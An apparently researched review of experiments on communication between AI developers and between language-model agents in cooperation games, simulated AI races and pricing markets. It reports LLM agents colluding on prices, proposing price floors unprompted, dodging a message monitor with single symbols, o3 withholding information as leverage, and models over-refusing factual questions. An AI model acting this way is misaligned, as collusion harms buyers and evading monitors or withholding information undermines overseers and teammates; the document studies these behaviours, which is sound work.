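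Paying the laggard wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader made regular payments, it would pull further ahead until *w* fell below 10 percent, then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. In extensions of the model, the deal can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

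The nuclear precedent is encouraging but hard to interpret. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but protection by nuclear-armed allies also helped persuade the others not to. Some critics think that civilian assistance spread weapons technology. An AI deal could have the same problem, because a discovery that the leader considers harmless might help the laggard with the work it promised to stop. The two sides would also need a way to measure what they owed each other. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or release particular results on a schedule. If the two sides were companies, the deal could raise problems under competition law, because one would be limiting its research in exchange for something valuable.

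### What developers exchange in practice

Actual exchanges between developers are much more modest. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), experts rated their agreement with possible safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Notifying other labs before deploying powerful models scored 0.4, the lowest of any item, compared with 0.9 for notifying the appropriate state authorities. The paper also reports some evidence that labs already told each other about coming releases.

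In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members' reports to each other aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how much they share or whether a warning has ever changed a rival's plans.

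OpenAI and Anthropic shared more openly that summer. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August 2025. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards so the other could run the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

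The exchange nearly met the early-warning paper's condition for credibility, because each company could check the other's findings on its own models. A competitor may also look harder for faults than the model's own developer. But the tests covered models that customers were already using, and neither company had to hand over its model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or show the other an unreleased system.

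Tests before release could prevent more harm, but their results are more sensitive because competitors could use them if they leaked. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers could reveal weaknesses and make it easier to steal a model. Less detailed reports might be safe to share.

The technology determines how much a warning can leave out and still be useful. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic methods of nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. More complex methods are harder to share because much of the knowledge is in scientists' heads, and scientists on both sides have to work together closely enough to pass it on without revealing secrets. Some AI safety findings may be as easy to share as a list of prompts that break a safeguard, while others may make sense only to someone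 who knows how the developer trained its model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared incident reporting among the research directions that span several areas of safety. It also includes hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing proprietary information. If such hardware worked, a developer could show a rival that it had paused after issuing a warning, without revealing what it had been building.

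## Language-model agents that may talk in cooperation games and simulated AI races

In theory, cheap talk helps most when rivals mainly need reassurance that the others will cooperate, as in the stag hunt. Several research groups have tested this by having language models play such games with and without a messaging channel.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a stag hunt with four players, each run by a different model. Hunting stag earns each player 10 points if all four do it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3 points. Without messages, the groups never cooperated. Cooperation rose sharply when each player could broadcast a single word before choosing. The most useful word was "stag", which made up 73 percent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't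 name an action.

Published figures for the rise in cooperation differ. One version of the paper gives a cooperation rate of 48.3 percent with messages, but *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites 96.7 percent for the same experiment. The higher figure is probably right. The version with the lower figure also gives a rate of 50 percent for groups made up of two pairs of related models, yet those groups earned a perfect 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if every model hunted stag in every round. Both rates are half of what they should be, as if the messaging stage had been counted as a second choice in each round.

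Talking can easily help players cooperate in this game. Hunting stag is worthwhile for a player who thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that all three others will do the same. If the three choose independently, each must be more than about 67 percent likely to hunt stag for the chance to be that high. Aumann's objection doesn't apply, because the safe option gives the same payoff whatever the others do, as in the Manchester game in which messages worked well.

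Part of the rise may also come from the wording of the prompt. In the version with messages, the prompt gave each player the goal of sending a message that would help it coordinate with the others, while players without a channel got no such encouragement.

Madmoun and Lahlou report an even larger effect in another game, played by OpenAI models. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a common pot. The pot is multiplied by four and split equally, and players can then spend tokens to punish each other. Allowing messages raised contributions from 0 to 100 percent and average payoffs over ten rounds from 192 to 480 tokens. At that multiplier, the game isn't a social dilemma, although the paper treats it as one, because a player gets back exactly one token for each token contributed and so loses nothing by contributing. With the multiplier of 1.6 used elsewhere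 in the paper, a player gets back only 0.4 of a token and has a reason to hold back.

### When one player lies

El Mir and colleagues repeated the four-player stag hunt over five rounds. In honest groups, all four players hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. The researchers then programmed one player to say "stag" every time but hunt hare.

No group could succeed with such a player in it, because hunting stag takes all four players. In the first round, 98 percent of the other players hunted stag. After they saw the lie, 43 percent did so in the second round, and the rate then stayed between 27 and 43 percent. They earned an average of 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have earned by ignoring the messages and hunting hare.

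The response to betrayal depended heavily on the model. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating permanently after the first betrayal. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate, although the liar's behaviour was visible in the game's history. The first group earned 2.42 points a round and the second only 0.45.

The liar in this experiment behaves more like a saboteur or a hacked agent than a competitor, because it loses points by lying. It gets 3 points a round, while players in honest groups average 8. The results therefore don't show how models would treat a rival that gains by breaking its word, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A single liar is also unusually powerful here because all four players must hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) sets up a stag hunt with corrupted reports in which the hunt can succeed without every player, so one defector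 need not ruin it.

### When players know they can't hear everyone

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see each message in groups with no liar. In one arrangement, each player saw only its two neighbours' words. In another, one central player saw everyone's word, and the rest saw only the central player's. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

| Who sees the messages | Players know about the limits | Players don't know |
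|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| Central player sees all, others see only the central player | 0% | 80% |

The players in both columns lost the same messages, so the loss of information can't explain the collapse in the first column. El Mir and colleagues suggest that players who know about the limits start to worry about what the unseen players intend.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers also removed the number of players from the prompt in the second column, which may explain why groups did better even when everyone could see everything. A player that sees two words and doesn't know the size of the group may also think it has heard from everybody. Either way, the models cooperated when they had no reason to think that anyone was missing from the conversation.

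Developers know who their main rivals are, which puts them closer to the first column. If two of them talk privately, even if only about safety, a third may become less willing to risk cooperating.

### One sentence before each round

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It used four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Two copies of the same model played one game for ten rounds without knowing when it would end. In half of the pairs, each player wrote one sentence to the other before every round, and both saw the messages before choosing.

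The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, *Snowdrift* and *Harmony*. In *Snowdrift*, each player would rather defect if the other cooperates and cooperate if the other defects. In *Harmony*, cooperating is better whatever the other does. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter of international relations. With 100 pairs for every combination, there were 19,200 pairs in total.

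On average, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and less steady in five. All five involved Gemma or Falcon in games presented as social or team situations.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
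|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Qwen and Granite account for 87 percent of the average fall. Without messages, both changed their action in almost every round, even in Harmony, where there is never a reason to defect. In most of those Harmony games, the two copies switched actions every round, usually cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply tend not to repeat their last action, though the experiment can't confirm this. The pattern doesn't look like distrust that a promise could reduce.

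A further test shows that the content of the messages explains only part of the effect. The researchers used recorded games to calculate how likely each model would be to switch if its partner's latest message were different. For Qwen, the real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, but irrelevant text also lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, irrelevant text lowered switching slightly more than the real message did. The latest message made almost no difference to Granite, so its much steadier play probably came from something that built up over the game, such as its own earlier messages.

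The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move. After a partner cooperated, a selfish message made Gemma about 12 points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. After a partner defected, the selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch.

### Why steadier play isn't the same as safer play

Depending on the game, messages also raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, and each player earned 0.4 to 1.0 points more per round. But the steadiness measure would have improved just as much if the models had settled on defecting.

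Suppose two developers play ten rounds and both rush every time. Their switching rate is zero because neither ever changes its action. Now suppose another pair is careful in every round, except that A rushes in round four and B responds by rushing in round five. Each developer has switched twice in nine opportunities, a rate of 22 percent. The second pair is much safer, but it looks less steady because B responded to a breach. The repeated-game arguments for safety pacts depend on that kind of response.

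Steadiness can still be useful. A rival that keeps changing its behavior for no reason is hard to make a pact with, and an overseer can more easily predict an agent that sticks to one policy. But steadiness doesn't show which policy the agent has adopted, and neither do higher payoffs, since a successful cartel would produce both.

### When sharing is free and agents still hold back

A channel also has to carry the information that others need. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test in which a group of agents shares a resource and has to leave enough of it for the future. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Removing communication showed that it was critical to the successes. Most models still failed when they could talk, largely because they couldn't work out how their actions would affect the group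 in the long term.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed nearly every reason for agents not to help each other. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each requiring four pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, the sender kept its copy, and messages were unlimited. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue.

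A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 percent of that total, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 percent. To find out why the models fell short, the researchers automated requests and replies separately. The agents mainly had to reply when requests were automated, and only had to make requests and submit their work when replies were.

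| Model | Normal rules | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer had to decide whether to share, so it could evidently do the rest of the job. Its private reasoning points the same way. In 39 percent of its recorded thoughts, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. The researchers found no such plans in the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

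The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share is weaker. Yadav and colleagues also describe it that way, but it answered 95 percent of requests under normal rules. Its results fell from 50 to 17 percent only when the system started making requests for everyone, so it may have struggled with the number of requests.

The paper's title also overstates its main result. Across the eight models, general capability and performance had almost no correlation, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

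When agents received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3 nearly tripled its output, to about half of the maximum. Telling o3 exactly what to do (ask, send, submit) raised its output by 83 percent. Hiding how well the other agents were doing helped some models but made Claude Sonnet 4 perform about 15 percent worse.

These agents were on the same side. Rival developers lose something when they share information, and the experiment suggests that an unrestricted channel won't make up for that loss. If some models bargain over information they lose nothing by sharing, an agent acting for a developer might well withhold a safety warning that has some value as a secret. Nobody has tested that, and o3 dates from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

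### High-stakes games without a conversation

*GT-HarmBench* tests how models choose in dangerous situations when they can't talk. It contains 1,535 scenarios about subjects such as autonomous weapons and election manipulation, each built as one of six simple games. A model reads the scenario from both players' points of view and chooses an action for each, so in effect it plays against itself. Across 15 models, 39 percent of choices weren't the best for the two players together.

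Cooperation varied more between models than between games. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Five of the models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the reverse of what the payoffs suggest. GPT-5.2, for example, cooperated 59 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 31 percent in the stag hunt. For models like these, reassurance that others will cooperate may not be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt.

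The researchers also tried five changes to the games. These improved results by up to 31 percent, and adding a mediator worked best. But the score counts only the two players' combined payoffs, so two companies that agreed on something profitable but harmful to others could get the highest score. This matters less in an arms race, where a joint limit also protects everyone else.

### Four models play their own developers

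An open-source simulation built in 2026 comes closer to a real race. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each play the company that made them and compete for computing power, money and influence. In each turn, which represents a year, a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, investing, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's influence. It can also send its rivals messages totalling up to 500 tokens (chunks of text that are often a little shorter than a word).

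Three models then rate the world's "prosperity" out of 100. Scores were higher in runs where the companies used the channel, and the builders had the impression that more communication led to more cooperation.

This is weak evidence that the channel helped. The builders ran the simulation dozens of times, for only three turns each, and didn't analyze the results statistically. They say that every player could always send messages, so the comparison seems to be between runs in which the models chose to talk and runs in which they didn't. Models that were already inclined to cooperate may have both talked more and scored higher.

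The players were always truthful about their actions, which removes the main problem with cheap talk, that players can bluff. The judges were Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so three of the four companies were played by models related to one of the judges. The panel also gave each company an alignment score, and when that score counted for more, it rewarded honest messages and restraint in buying computing power. If the judges favored the same behavior when scoring prosperity, the companies could have raised that score just by sending each other friendly messages.

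The list of actions is a deeper problem because it doesn't let a company test a model for longer, pause its development or sign an agreement that others can check. The builders suggest adding safety commitments and agreements later. Until then, companies can use messages to persuade a rival to buy fewer chips or stop attacking others' influence, but they can't make a safety pact.

The builders compare their results with those of Intelligence Rising, a set of workshops in which people role-play the future of AI. In both, power became concentrated, races were destabilising, countries formed blocs, and supply disruptions slowed AI without stopping it. Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the simulation starts with companies of unequal strength in two rival countries and its builders schedule the supply disruptions. None of the shared patterns concerns what the companies said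 to each other, so the workshops don't support the claim that the communication channel improved the outcome.

### Do the models understand the race?

Because a model can pick sensible-looking actions without understanding the game, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested comprehension before interpreting behaviour. They used the race from the *Falling Behind* experiment, which lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front wins 100 points but may lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it acted unsafely. Players see each other's earlier actions but exchange no messages.

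The researchers put 685 questions about the game to Qwen 2.5 7B, a model that Lorè and colleagues also used.

| What the model had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

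So Qwen could repeat the rules but usually couldn't apply them as the race went on. A player that can't tell who is ahead can't respond to news that a rival is close behind, even if its actions look like a response.

Qwen's choices also changed with details that should have been irrelevant. When the researchers described the game as a technology race, Qwen never chose an unsafe step at any of three levels of risk, but when they told other stories about the same game, it chose unsafely up to a third of the time. They then replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the story affected Qwen's choices only when P meant safe. When they gave Qwen the correct figures for each choice, its rate of unsafe choices went from 52 to 61 percent, although the margins of error overlap.

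The paper then compares seven newer models with people. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe step 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but similar averages can come from very different ways of playing. The paper also groups similar races into 11 patterns. People showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns in which both sides chose the safe step in the first round.

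One sentence in the prompt could also reverse how a model reacted to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. When the prompt described the company's executive with a line from the top of a scale of attitudes to risk, the rates were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. A study that used only one of these prompts could have found a clear effect of position that was reversed under the other.

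The detailed comprehension test covered only Qwen, which is small and old by 2026 standards. The newer models may understand the race much better, but their choices alone can't show that they do.

### From simulated rivals to real developers

These experiments are most directly useful for predicting what AI agents will do, such as when a company lets its language model negotiate with a rival's, because they test the same kind of system. But the results change with the model, the prompt and the labels on the choices, so a company would need to test its own agent in a situation close to the real one.

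A developer is harder to simulate. Executives, staff, investors and governments shape its decisions over months, under lawyers' scrutiny and with billions of dollars at stake. A model that plays OpenAI for three turns faces none of these pressures. It may be drawing on what people have written about OpenAI, so its behaviour could be plausible but inaccurate.

Simulations can still compare different kinds of channel cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody can do with real developers. For example, El Mir and colleagues' finding about unseen messages suggests that partial disclosure of private talks might unsettle the companies left out, and researchers could test that with people. The drop from 100 to 5 percent is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among companies.

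The most useful experiment on whether developers should talk would randomly assign which players can message each other, and would let them hide their progress and lie about it. Players would also need the option to test for longer or pause, and the researchers would first have to check that the players understood the race. The researchers would also have to measure harm to people outside the game separately. Otherwise, communication would look successful even if two players used their messages to take turns running dangerous systems, as the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes prefer to do.

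## Price-fixing by AI sellers that can message one another

When AI sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. But language-model sellers often charge high prices without exchanging any messages, so measuring the effect of a messaging channel requires comparing how the same sellers behave with and without it.

### High prices without messages

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer that several research groups have built on. Two sellers, each run by GPT-4, offer similar products for 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to supply. In every period, each agent sets a price, then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents can't message each other. GPT-4 retains no information between periods, so each agent receives the last 100 periods of market history and the notes it wrote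 in the previous period.

The agents also never see the formula for demand. If the sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one sells

100 × *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 1), where *e*₁ = exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25),

and *e*₂ is the same expression with *p*₂. The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither.

At the *competitive price*, 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. At the *cartel price*, 1.93, their combined profit is highest. By the formula, each seller earns about 22 per period when both charge the competitive price and 34 when both charge the cartel price. If one drops to 1.66 while the other stays at the cartel price, the first earns 41 and the second 20. A single period is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, but over many periods the threat of later price cuts can keep the price up, as in the repeated games above.

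Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In the first, they added that it should not do anything that undermines profitability. In the second, they added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with the first, sometimes even above the cartel price.

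The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers restarted finished runs from an earlier point, with an agent's notes replaced by text about avoiding a price war. Prices came out higher, so the notes seem to have influenced the agents' pricing.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a newer and cheaper model that has also been superseded, and confirmed only part of the result. With the first prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only 29 percent did with the second, and the average price with that prompt was below the competitive price. The wording still affected prices, but high prices were no longer the outcome with both prompts, as they had been with GPT-4.

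Garra then tested three ways to lower prices. The table shows how far the average price had moved from the competitive price (0 percent) towards the cartel price (100 percent).

| Intervention | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | −17% |
| A warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 24% | −4% |
| Hidden damages for overcharging | 8% | −9% |
| A third seller with random prices | −37% | −57% |

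The hidden damages reduced each seller's profit by the probability of detection multiplied by its accumulated overcharges. The agents saw only the lower profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had guessed the reason. The third seller set its prices randomly around 1.47, the competitive price before it joined. Adding a third seller lowers the competitive price to 1.38, and the figures in the last row are adjusted for this.

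The ranking is tentative because there were only seven runs for each prompt and intervention. The damages would also be harder to apply outside a simulation, because a regulator would first have to work out the competitive price.

### More sellers, and different ones

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same demand formula to test what makes silent collusion break down. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each set-up had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

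| Sellers | Average price | Published price rise | Rise above the competitive price for that many sellers | Average periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | Never |

The published figures compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the demand formula, the competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The fourth column corrects for this. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but their customers still paid at least 15 percent above the competitive price. This is a minimum because the published price for five sellers is the lowest that any of them charged in the last period.

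Adding a third seller raised the price, although economists usually expect more competitors to make collusion harder. The price of 2.00 is exactly the cartel price for three sellers, but it is also a round number, so the agents may have settled on it without working out that it was the most profitable.

Keppo and colleagues also tested sellers that differed from each other. When one agent's prompt told it to consider only current profit, the price rise fell from 22 to 10 percent. When one agent wasn't given its rival's past prices, the rise fell to 7 percent. They also paired a language model with a Q-learning program, a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error how much each price tends to earn. Prices rose 2 percent if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing algorithms disrupts collusion entirely. Their test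 for stable prices supports this, but the 8 percent rise was no better for buyers than the 7 percent rise when one seller lacked data.

Pairing the model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model from the same family barely helped buyers, as prices still rose 21 percent. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow it. A market in which every seller uses a different size of the same model may therefore be less varied than it appears.

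### Telling the agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues ran a further test on GPT-5-mini, with five runs per set-up. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, 57 percent above the competitive price. When prompted to avoid collusion but not told how, they charged 1.04, just above cost.

Neither price makes much business sense. Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 24 per period at a price of 2.31, hardly more than the 22 it would earn by competing, because so many customers stop buying. At 1.04, each earns about 2. A company that added the instruction would lose nine tenths of its competitive profit, so it has little reason to add it. Keppo and colleagues also point out that outsiders couldn't easily check whether a company had done so.

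The low price may reflect poor judgement as well as obedience. GPT-5-mini sellers aiming only for current profit charged 1.05 with no instruction about collusion. In this market, the most profitable price for the current period is always above 1.25, whatever the rival charges, so the model was apparently undercutting by far more than was profitable. When one of the two sellers couldn't see its rival's prices, the same instruction produced a price of 1.44, close to the competitive level.

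The way a company connects a model to the market can matter as much as the prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) includes markets with identical products, where the cheapest seller wins every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that set a new price every period, using a full history that included their rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices drifted down towards cost when agents saw only a summary of their own profits and chose probabilities for different prices at intervals, such as every 25 periods. Sellers that cannot message one another can therefore end up charging almost any price between cost and the cartel price, and sometimes more.

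### An early test with conversation

In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), Han, Wu and Xiao let two GPT-4 sellers talk before setting prices. The sellers could exchange messages on any subject up to three times per round, and they were discussing pricing within the first 20 rounds. The competitive price was 6 and the cartel price was 8. Prices settled at around 7 when the sellers could not talk, but were close to 8 after about 1,000 rounds when they could. Conversation also cut the time they took to reach a stable price above the competitive level from more than 300 rounds to fewer than 50.

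Messaging made prices less steady, the opposite of its usual effect in Lorè and colleagues' games. The agents often told each other before trying a new price, so the other was less likely to treat the change as an attack. They kept experimenting, and the price kept rising slowly. When the researchers reran the market from round 400 without messages, prices quickly settled.

When both sellers charge the same price *p*, each sells 1,400 − 100*p* units, and each unit costs the seller 2. This demand formula lets us calculate who paid for the last part of the price rise.

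| Price | Each seller's sales | Each seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (competitive) | 800 | 3,200 |
| 7 (without messages) | 700 | 3,500 |
| 8 (cartel) | 600 | 3,600 |

Raising the price from 7 to 8 earns each seller only 100 more per round, while its customers lose about 650 from paying more and buying less. A messaging channel can therefore cost buyers a lot even if it adds little to sellers' profits. But the appendix lists only one run with conversation throughout, so the result is an early illustration of how messages could raise prices and weak evidence of how often they do.

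### Five sellers and five buyers

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which the buyers were also language models. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. The market then paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

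In the standard version, every seller could send one message per round to all the others, and the prompt didn't suggest what to write. The researchers compared this with a version without messages, then added two kinds of pressure. In one, a second model checked the messages for signs of collusion, and the prompt warned sellers that they could lose their trading licences. In the other, the chief executive wrote in a note that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and would decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy margins.

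| All sellers run on GPT-4.1 | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and the executive's note | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, oversight and the note | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

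Messaging clearly changed the sellers' asking prices. Sellers who could message one another kept their asking prices above $90 on average, and these prices became more alike over time. Without messaging, average asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. GPT-4.1-mini, which saw the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also rated their intention to coordinate higher when they could message one another.

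It is less clear that the sellers succeeded. The intervals with and without messages overlap for both trade prices and profit, and average profit was lower with messages. A rough calculation, dividing profit by the average margin, suggests that sellers who could message one another made only a little over half as many trades as those who could not. Their asks may have been too high for the buyers. They did better towards the end, so 30 rounds may have been too few to show what a more experienced group could achieve.

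Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, supply equals demand at any price in that range. A price above $90 therefore means sellers got more than half the gain from a trade, which they could also do by bargaining hard on their own. The comparisons between versions don't depend on this benchmark.

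Oversight lowered the price by $4.28, and here the intervals don't overlap. The experiment can't show which part of the oversight worked, because sellers received a warning, knew that someone was reading their messages, and lost most of their channel if the overseer gave them its worst score. Some then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

Once the executive's note was added, oversight made almost no difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put pressure from their own company ahead of avoiding punishment. The note's wording suggests a simpler explanation. It told each seller that management was measuring the average price of its trades, so a seller had a reason to hold out for a high price whatever its rivals did. The researchers acknowledge that sellers may have been reluctant to lower prices even if they weren't colluding.

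They also compared seller models, using a mixture of buyers. Groups of GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average, groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, and mixed groups at $89.37. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a deal. Mixed groups earned the most, at $638, compared with $603 for GPT-4.1 and $536 for Claude, but all of these intervals overlap. Both developers have since replaced these models, so the comparison is weak evidence about their current ones.

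### Price floors in an optional chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on auctions with 13 models from several developers. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, each aiming to maximise its own profit. They could message each other publicly or privately. Nothing in the prompts suggested coordination.

All 13 models used the chat to coordinate prices in at least some games. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns winning trades and urged each other not to undercut. A Gemini 2.5 Pro seller wrote, "We must stay firm and not undercut." OpenAI's o3 rated each game's messages for illegality out of 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4, and was 51 percent for o3 itself.

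These figures measure how often a model judged the messages to be illegal, and the post doesn't compare prices with and without the chat. Some high scores went to deals between one buyer and one seller. In a version in which sellers couldn't message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The judge gave this 9 out of 10. The arrangement may have shut out other traders, but it is close to ordinary bargaining.

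The author cautions that the simulation is a game with some unrealistic rules, such as trading at the midpoint, even though the prompts used the language of real trading. The prompts described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with another system handling risk checks. An agent could have taken this to mean that compliance wasn't its job. The author leaves open whether an explicit ban on coordinating prices would have changed the results.

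The auctions show that models from many developers will propose price-fixing without being asked, but not how long the agreements would last once a seller saw a profit in breaking them.

### Does anyone punish a cheat?

A cartel lasts only if cheating doesn't pay. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this directly by making one seller cheat:

1. They let a market run, then copy it, including the agents' histories and notes and the random numbers that will shape their next answers.
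2. In one copy, they force a seller to cut its price for a single period, for example by 10 percent.
3. They let both copies continue and compare how the other seller behaves in each.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one has to cut its price to 1.63. Even a rival that maximizes only current profit would lower its price by roughly 5 to 8 cents, because its best price depends on what the other charges. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the original cut is unprofitable. Q-learning programs met both conditions, lowering their prices by 1.3 times the original cut. A language model instructed to punish also met them.

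The test can distinguish between sellers whose prices look identical. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either an opponent that copied the agent's last price or one that regularly undercut it. When the agents played against copies of themselves, both groups charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But agents trained against the copying opponent ignored a 10 percent price cut, so cheating was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting opponent matched the cut in full, which made cheating unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

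Of nine pricing agents that had only received a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It matched price cuts almost exactly but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Others wrote about price wars but never started one. Some high prices seem to have come from habit. When the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, which shouldn't affect how competitive a market is, the result changed in six of seven set-ups.

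Tran and Yu also weaken one piece of evidence that sellers punished each other in the original GPT-4 experiment. Fish and colleagues had found that sellers' prices tended to follow their rival's earlier prices. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a seller that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish its rival.

The version with messages used a different market, in which a few traders privately know what an asset is worth. The more they trade, the more the price moves against them. They would earn more together if each traded less, and trading more counts as cheating. When Qwen3-8B traders could send one message per period, they proposed acting together 79 to 84 percent of the time. None threatened to punish cheating, and none responded when the researchers forced another trader to cheat.

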